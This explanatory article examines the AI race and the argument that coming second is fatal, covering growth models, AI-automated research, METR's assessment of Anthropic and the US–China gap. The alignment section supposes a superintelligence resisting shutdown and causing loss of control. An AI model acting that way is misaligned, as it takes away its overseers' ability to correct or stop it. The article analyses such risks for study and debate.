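# The race between AI developers and the argument that coming second is fatal

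## The race between AI developers and the argument that coming second is fatal

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them defend their speed by arguing that whoever first builds very advanced AI will gain a lasting, overwhelming advantage, so coming second is fatal. This is the first-mover argument, and those who accept it have a reason to cut precautions. A company may release a model before it has finished testing it, and a government may decide not to require the tests at all.

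### Who is racing, and for what

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The American ones include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; Google; and Meta. The best-known in China are DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Alibaba (the Qwen models). The American companies have led, but the Chinese ones have been catching up quickly (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*), although US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced chips out of China.

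Both governments take part too. In July 2025 the US government published a plan called *Winning the AI Race*, in which the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal policy actions. In China, official priorities and the industry's own constraints have pushed developers to race "along other axes of progress", as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts it. Other countries are usually seen as having little chance of catching up, but Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) expects new defence spending to challenge that assumption.

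The competitors most need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run AI. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. More data and more compute have steadily produced better models for at least a decade, so the race also involves export rules for chips and even power stations. In July 2026 President Donald Trump said that the AI industry alone would require the United States to double its electricity supply, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

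Competitors have different aims. Companies want revenue and the prestige that attracts investors and researchers, while governments want growth and military power. Some of the people involved want to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They often name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the step before it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In practice, the competitors' motives overlap. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, by Stefka Schmid and three co-authors, found that economic and security interests were mixed with a desire for status, and that countries rarely used opportunities to cooperate across borders.

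### Three things called a race

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen objects to the word "race". A race has a finish line, a winner and a loser, and talk of an AI race also suggests that the winner will gain a decisive edge over the loser. Whether any of this is true depends on which of three quite different situations the speaker means.

One view treats the race as a market contest with many prizes. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, classes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and telecommunications. A country that was slow to build power stations lost some growth, but it could still build them later. On this view, much of the reward goes to those who use the technology well, whether or not they invented it. The China analyst Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, therefore prefers to speak of winning "the AI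 future" rather than "winning the AI race". Winning that future includes building more power generation and helping ordinary firms use the models.

In a technology race with one prize, whoever finishes first takes everything. A patent race comes close to this, because the inventor who files second may have an equally good device and still get nothing. A competitor who loses by a week does no better than one who loses by ten years. Near the end of the race, it can therefore make sense to spend almost anything to gain a few days.

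In an arms race, each side reacts to the other's strength, and the race can go on indefinitely without a finish line. What one side builds to feel safe makes the other feel less safe, so the other builds as well. Scholars of international relations call this trap the security dilemma. A mistaken belief about the rival is enough to start it.

Two of these races centred on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen grants that the race to get it first during the Second World War "really did matter". He is much less sure that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War, even though there were far more weapons by then.

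The first-mover argument depends on the race having a single prize, but people often support it with evidence about the other two kinds of race, market contests and arms races. A Chinese company's sales abroad, for example, are relevant to a market contest, and a new military programme is relevant to an arms race. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that for years people spoke of an AI race without making clear whether they meant a race to world domination or another economic competition.

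### How the argument arose

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

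People who quote Good's 1965 paper usually leave out two parts of it, as James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The opening sentence says that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of the machine. The famous line that this would be the last invention man need ever make also has a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good therefore already wanted the machine built soon, though on Barrat's reading he was worried about the general state of the world (nuclear weapons, pollution, war) and not about any particular competitor. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in the opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines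 from taking over.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if one project goes through an intelligence explosion before its rivals, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. This is more likely if the transition is very fast, because the leader may finish before anyone else has properly begun. A slow transition leaves time for several projects to get there at about the same time.

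On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The remark has long been cited as evidence that states are racing for supremacy. Meyer (2017) reports in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that in the same talk Putin also called it strongly undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the entire world if it came to lead.

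In the United States, the argument was at first mainly a case against regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the Senate in May 2023 that rules might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz dates the stronger version, with world order at stake, to 2024 and credits two essays with spreading it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the military balance. But whoever leads on superintelligence, he argued, will have "a decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, use it for "robust military superiority", and share the benefits of AI with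 countries that join. That same year, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

By 2026 the argument that coming second is fatal had become a slogan. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters that September, "Whoever wins AI wins." He was answering a question about slowing down, a day after Amodei had called on the industry to do so to let safety measures catch up and Altman had agreed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. Companies make the same case for themselves. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in August 2026 on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

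### The argument in five premises

Few of these speakers set out every step. Written in full, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A lead in AI grows.
2. Those who are behind cannot catch up in time.
3. A large lead becomes power that no one can resist.
4. The winner controls its AI.
5. The rival is racing too, and its victory would be far worse than one's own.

Conclusion: hurry, even at some cost in safety.

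"Lead" can mean two things in the first premise. A time lead is how many months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. If progress speeds up, the capability lead grows even if the follower stays exactly six months behind.

Premises 2 and 3 have to fit together, because "in time" means before the leader has turned its better AI into power. If that takes the leader two years, a follower who needs five is too late, but one who needs six months may still be early enough. Wang applies this point to the whole idea, arguing that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, it is not obvious that the United States would keep a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb".

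Premise 4 rests on the technical problem of alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system, partly by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals in directly. They can shape what it does this way without learning why it does it. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in a new situation. If a very capable system turned out to have the wrong goals, the result could be loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop it. This could happen without malice, which Rendall and colleagues illustrate with the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but whose hydroelectric dam floods an anthill. People could not count on switching the system off either, since almost any goal is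 easier to reach for a system that is still running, and a superintelligence would therefore have reason to prevent the attempt.

The fifth premise claims both that the rival is racing to build the technology and that it would do terrible things with it. The argument needs both claims. If a rival that would do terrible things with the technology is not trying to build it, racing to build it ourselves may persuade the rival to try. And there is little to gain by beating a rival that would use the technology much as we would.

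Hurrying raises the chance of winning but, if it means taking fewer precautions, also raises the chance of disaster. It is worthwhile only if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much worse the rival's victory would be than one's own, exceeds the extra chance of disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still decline to hurry because the added risk is too large.

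Mateusz divides the case differently, into four theses about the United States: that AI able to give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible; that it would be good for the US to have that advantage first; that the US can get there soon enough to justify the investment; and that racing is its best bet even after rivals react. Mateusz observes that most of the debate concerns only the last thesis and takes the others for granted. None of the four addresses whether the winner could control its AI, and loss of control appears only as one of the dangers that racing creates. Control needs its own premise, because a country that cannot steer its AI gains nothing by building it first.

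### What "fatal" can mean

The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" leaves open what happens to everyone else. They might go bankrupt, live under the winner's rule, or die, and the premises play a different role in the argument for each outcome.

For a company, fatal may mean bankruptcy. Customers, investors and researchers drift to the leader, and the follower runs out of money before it can catch up. This version of the argument needs the first two premises in a commercial form, but it doesn't require the rival to be wicked or to gain irresistible power. It also provides a weaker justification for racing, because the harm to a bankrupt company's owners and staff is no reason to impose a risk on the rest of the world. The company could add that whoever replaced it would be more careless, but that brings back the fifth premise, with another company in place of the hostile state.

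When governments speak of losing, they more often mean subjugation, in which the rival dictates terms and the country can no longer decide its own affairs. For this version of the argument, the third premise must hold in full, because a country can still resist or bargain with a rival that is merely much stronger. The fourth must hold for the rival as well, because a government that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to rule anybody. The country that hurries must also be able to control its own AI, or winning will not protect it.

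On the extinction reading, the fourth premise fails for the rival, because its AI escapes and everyone dies, including the rival's own citizens. This danger does not depend on leads or dominance, since any careless developer might build the system that escapes. Leads matter only for the proposed remedy, which requires us to build the AI first, keep control where the rival would have lost it, and then hold enough power to stop anyone else from building an uncontrolled system. If nobody can yet control such a system, finishing first gives no protection. A critic whom Mateusz quotes calls that a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes.

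## Does a lead in AI grow by itself?

Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress, one always six months behind the other. The size of the capability lead then depends on how fast both of them are moving. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 1.4 times ahead. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is 3.2 times ahead, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. (The ratio is 2^(6/T), where T is the doubling time in months.)

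*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At this pace, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's can.

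That doesn't make the leader's models three times as useful or dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and capability has no natural unit, so one AI can be "three times" as capable as another only on a particular measure.

### When the gap widens and when it does not

In June 2026 Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks and opportunities of AI would "compound surprisingly quickly". Exponential growth does not by itself increase a leader's advantage relative to a follower growing at the same rate. If two savings accounts earn the same interest rate and one starts with 1.4 times as much money as the other, the difference in dollars grows every year, but the larger balance is still 1.4 times the smaller one decades later.

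A simple equation covers this case and the alternatives:

dA/dt = A^(1+b)

A is the capability of a developer's AI and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, with time in units that suit the case. The percentage growth rate is A^b, so b determines whether that rate falls, stays the same or rises as the AI gets better. With b = 0, growth is exponential and the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays constant. With b above 0, the ratio grows without limit. With b below 0, it shrinks towards one, so the follower's AI ends up almost as capable as the leader's even though it is still six months behind.

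The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's under three values of b. The leader starts out twice as capable as the follower, which is six months behind.

| Type of growth | Now | 3 months later | 5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −1 (the same amount added each month) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| b = 0 (exponential) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| b = 1 (faster than exponential) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

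With b = 1, the leader's capability becomes infinite after six months. Real capability can't become infinite, so b would have to fall at some point, and how far the leader gets before then matters a great deal.

A capability lead can also grow for a while without any of this if progress speeds up once. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months and the follower is six months behind, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to six months for the leader now and for the follower half a year later, the ratio rises to 2 over those six months and then stays there. An "exponential advantage" that keeps growing requires faster-than-exponential growth or repeated speed-ups.

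### How AI research done by AI could supply it

To build a better model, researchers think of a change, write the code, test it in small experiments, study the results and put whatever worked into the next large training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company handed parts of this cycle to AI. Until 2023 its employees wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had coding agents that could write and edit whole files. If a model shortens the cycle, the next model arrives sooner and can shorten it again. This is a mild form of recursive self-improvement, in which people still direct the research.

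In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider the strong form, in which AI could do the whole cycle alone while the supply of chips stayed fixed. A developer could run copies of its AI researcher on the chips it already has, and would soon have orders of magnitude more researchers than there are leading human ones. These would find ways to get the same performance from less computing. The developer could then run more AI researchers on the same chips, or train a cleverer model with the same amount of computing, and the larger or better workforce would look for the next saving. The loop could be so fast because no step has to wait for a new chip factory.

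According to Forethought, automation would make progress much faster than it is today, whether or not progress then kept accelerating. It might not keep accelerating, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work.

Economists have a standard model of this contest, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

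dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once AI does it, L grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of L gives

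dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier growth equation, with b = λ − β. With a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

Participants in the debate usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the workforce of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the feedback loop still speeds up progress at first, but the effect then fades.

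Researchers can estimate r from periods when human effort and software efficiency both grew steadily, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every six months and effort doubled every twelve, r would be 2.

To measure software progress, Forethought collected estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The computing needed for training halved about every 16 months in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. The language-model figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running language models has halved roughly every four months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose six months, a figure between the two for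 language models. That may be a little fast, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold over seven years, or by half about every nine months.

Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. That number has probably grown more slowly than software has improved, so they concluded that r is likely above 1 and that the first AI able to automate its own development could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months.

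### Harder ideas, scarce compute and the slowest step

Cunningham and colleagues note that in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. This counts against Forethought's case but doesn't refute it, because the products of those industries never worked as researchers on their own successors. It does mean that the case depends entirely on AI speeding up AI research. Without that speedup, AI progress on a fixed amount of research effort would slow down too.

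A more damaging objection is that past progress came not only from a growing number of researchers but also from far more compute for testing their ideas. An estimate that credits all the progress to people will exaggerate what additional AI researchers could achieve with the same chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute about two-thirds of the weight among the inputs to research and labour one-third. Because automation multiplies only the labour, on those weights the returns that matter for the loop fall about threefold, to below 1, which is too low to sustain an intelligence explosion.

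Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs. A fixed stock of chips can then run more experiments each year, and training runs, which might otherwise delay progress by taking months each, can finish sooner. The strength of this reply depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Some algorithms may prove useful only at larger scales, and small experiments would miss them.

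Data on real developers are inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute. They fitted two versions of their model to the same data and got conflicting estimates.

Compute is one example of a more general problem, that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research as a whole would go at most ten times faster. Besides compute for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks: high-quality data, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training, and human labour, if AI agents turn out to lack the "taste" to choose good research questions. Any of these could push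 b back below zero after a period of acceleration. But ten times today's pace would still be very fast, and the limit rises whenever AI takes over more of the remaining tenth.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic, where METR had staff for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

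METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

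If the 1.9 figure is right, a six-month lead now equals as many points on the index as a lead of more than 11 months once did. Measured in points, the capability lead has grown, even if every follower is still the same number of months behind.

It is less clear whether other developers have kept pace. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. The difference could mean that a leader is pulling away, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

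AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration there, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

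Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so competition limits what the public can learn about one of the premises used to justify competing.

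In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible in the private version that the speed-up did exceed 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

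Unreleased models also matter to the finding. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument is much harder to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

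Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much labour would have to increase to produce a doubling. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends in turn on labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two equal weight, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, which raises the required increase in labour to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up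 at about twelvefold.

If Cotra is right, it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company. The same estimate also supports the sceptics, because ten times the labour has only doubled progress, so scarce compute and harder ideas are already offsetting most of the gain.

METR's assessment is about speed, but the outcome of the growth equation depends on b. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that AI can progress rapidly without amplifying itself, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. A doubled pace is compatible with a positive, zero or negative b.

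Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback directly. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but appears to be rising. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on how much engineers said AI tools helped them. They published it in September, two months before METR's assessment.

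The assessment changed the mind of one of the people who had made Forethought's original case, though less than one might expect. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. Better AI has added much more research labour than Davidson had expected. That labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress while compute grew no faster than before, which rules out the view that labour is nearly useless without extra compute. But compute could still become the limit a little later, and some algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

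Full automation of AI research and development may be close. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's work in this area in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The share of work that Claude leads may also differ a good deal from its share of progress, since a company will probably hand over the more routine projects first.

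In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and forecast what they call a superhuman AI researcher for late 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their other methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. A share that rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is a weak basis for extrapolation, but these forecasters had been too cautious before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's figures imply.

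Informed people still disagree about what happens next, though less than the tone of the debate suggests. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast on which Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance above 50%.

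### Six months on a steeper path

Even if Kokotajlo is right, the time lead doesn't grow by itself, because the follower's AI researchers also improve, only later. It lengthens if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more chips, and shortens if the follower can copy the leader's work.

A six-month lead covers more progress when research is faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's illustrative scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research with a given amount of compute becomes ten times faster during the transition. The transition takes 18 months, but the last half of the gain in capability takes only about three.

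On Gan's curve, a leader with a six-month head start has covered about 10% of the distance when the follower starts. When the leader reaches the end, the follower has covered about 29%, so the gap has grown sevenfold. The follower reaches the end six months later, unless the leader has used that time to stop it.

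## Can those who are behind catch up?

The six-month lag in Gan's scenario is fixed, but real followers can shorten their lag by copying the leader. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much of the leader's work they can obtain and how quickly.

### How followers learn what the leader knows

Developers who are behind can learn most easily from published papers. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google in generative AI, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in the Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Companies have since become more secretive, but their researchers still change employers and take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed.

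In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. This transfers only part of the ability, but it costs far less than the original research. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Outsiders don't know how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

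Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would immediately eliminate the leader's time lead on that model, because whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. The thief would still need chips to run it and would have to work out how to build the next one. Arbel and Tokson consider the networked data centres of private companies easier targets than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

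Some developers give away their models' weights. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same method failed against Chrome. Until recently, breaking into Firefox this way took a great deal of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

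Even a follower with no access to the leader's model learns from its release that the approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it had made it. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it could compute for longer before answering, but nobody knew whether this would work on a large scale. After o1's release, competitors could put their effort into a method they knew worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, R1 scored 140, above the September preview of o1 (136) and below the full version that OpenAI released in December (143).

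### First place among the American companies

Epoch AI scores a model on the index by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable the model must be to get its results. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues give the previous high as 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of five points equals a little over four months of progress.

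That conversion is rough. The record in June was 162, so the frontier gained almost 12 points in the next five months. At that pace, five points is only about two months.

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in eight days. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by 17 November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the index with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI could close a four-month gap this quickly because its next model was nearly ready when Anthropic's came out.

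Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record on Epoch's index passed from one company to another five times. Google took it from OpenAI twice and lost it within a month both times, and then Anthropic took it. OpenAI had regained it by the autumn and held it until Fable 5.2 appeared. On a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and Fable 5.2 had replaced it by 17 November. Within about three weeks, each of the three companies had been first on at least one of the two indexes.

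So a lead of a few months among these companies is temporary. But they have comparable talent and money, and all of them can buy the best chips. China's developers are a harder test of whether a follower can catch up, and they are the rivals American politicians have in mind.

### How far behind China is

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Epoch AI found that, through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 the estimates varied considerably, partly because they were based on different tests.

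The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI works for one of the competitors, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which are harder for developers to train for. Epoch's index also puts the two models close together, with 149 points for V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5.

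Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It did beat the best American models at designing web pages, but on Epoch's index it scored 157, five points behind the best public model. Moonshot was as far behind Anthropic in July as OpenAI was for a week in November. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, estimated that American models had reached Kimi K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier.

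The gap was much wider in hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on tests where leading American models averaged 76%. For someone worried about cyberwar, this result matters more than the one for web pages.

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at 3%. These percentages are a poor measure of how many months behind the follower is. On a test with a maximum score, the leader runs out of room to improve, so the follower's score gets closer even if it is still just as many months behind.

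By late November, the news had become worse for Chinese developers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put their lag at up to nine months. Reuters, in a report relayed by the Russian news site BFM.ru (2026), attributed the slowdown to new American limits on chip exports and to stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. Epoch's scores make nine months plausible. American models passed Kimi K3's level in February or early March, so a Chinese developer that still had nothing better than Kimi K3 on 9 November would have been eight to nine months behind.

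To stay ahead of China, a leader must stay ahead of more than one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. Epoch's scores support the claim that the top Chinese company keeps changing, but not that there are dozens of contenders. Six models set a new Chinese record between January and July 2026, and each came from a different company than the one before it. If one of these companies stumbles, another is likely to be close behind.

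### What public models leave out

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but developers use their best models before they sell them. scaling01 notes that some version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available to the company's staff on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got the model on 7 April. The public could not buy a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, until 9 June. For those three and a half months, anyone who compared public models would have underestimated Anthropic's lead.

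Scaling01 also separates two meanings of "months behind". It can mean how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, or how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal only if both sides keep moving at the same speed. Almost every published figure measures the first, but premise 2 is about the second, which requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. That is nine to 11 months after Mythos Preview's April release, or about twice Kimi K3's apparent lag.

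The hidden part of the gap was probably still large at the end of 2026, since Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced that December. But Chinese companies can hide models too, and several have begun to keep their best ones proprietary.

### Whether the leader can stop the copying

A leader can publish nothing, guard its weights and keep its best model for its own researchers. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use, or take hints from a method they have not heard of. If the model speeds up AI research, the leader may pull further ahead while it waits. But sales of one model fund the next. A company that holds its best model back for long loses revenue to competitors that don't, and it still cannot stop its staff from leaving.

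Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing tiny circuits, and Chinese manufacturers have no access to it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

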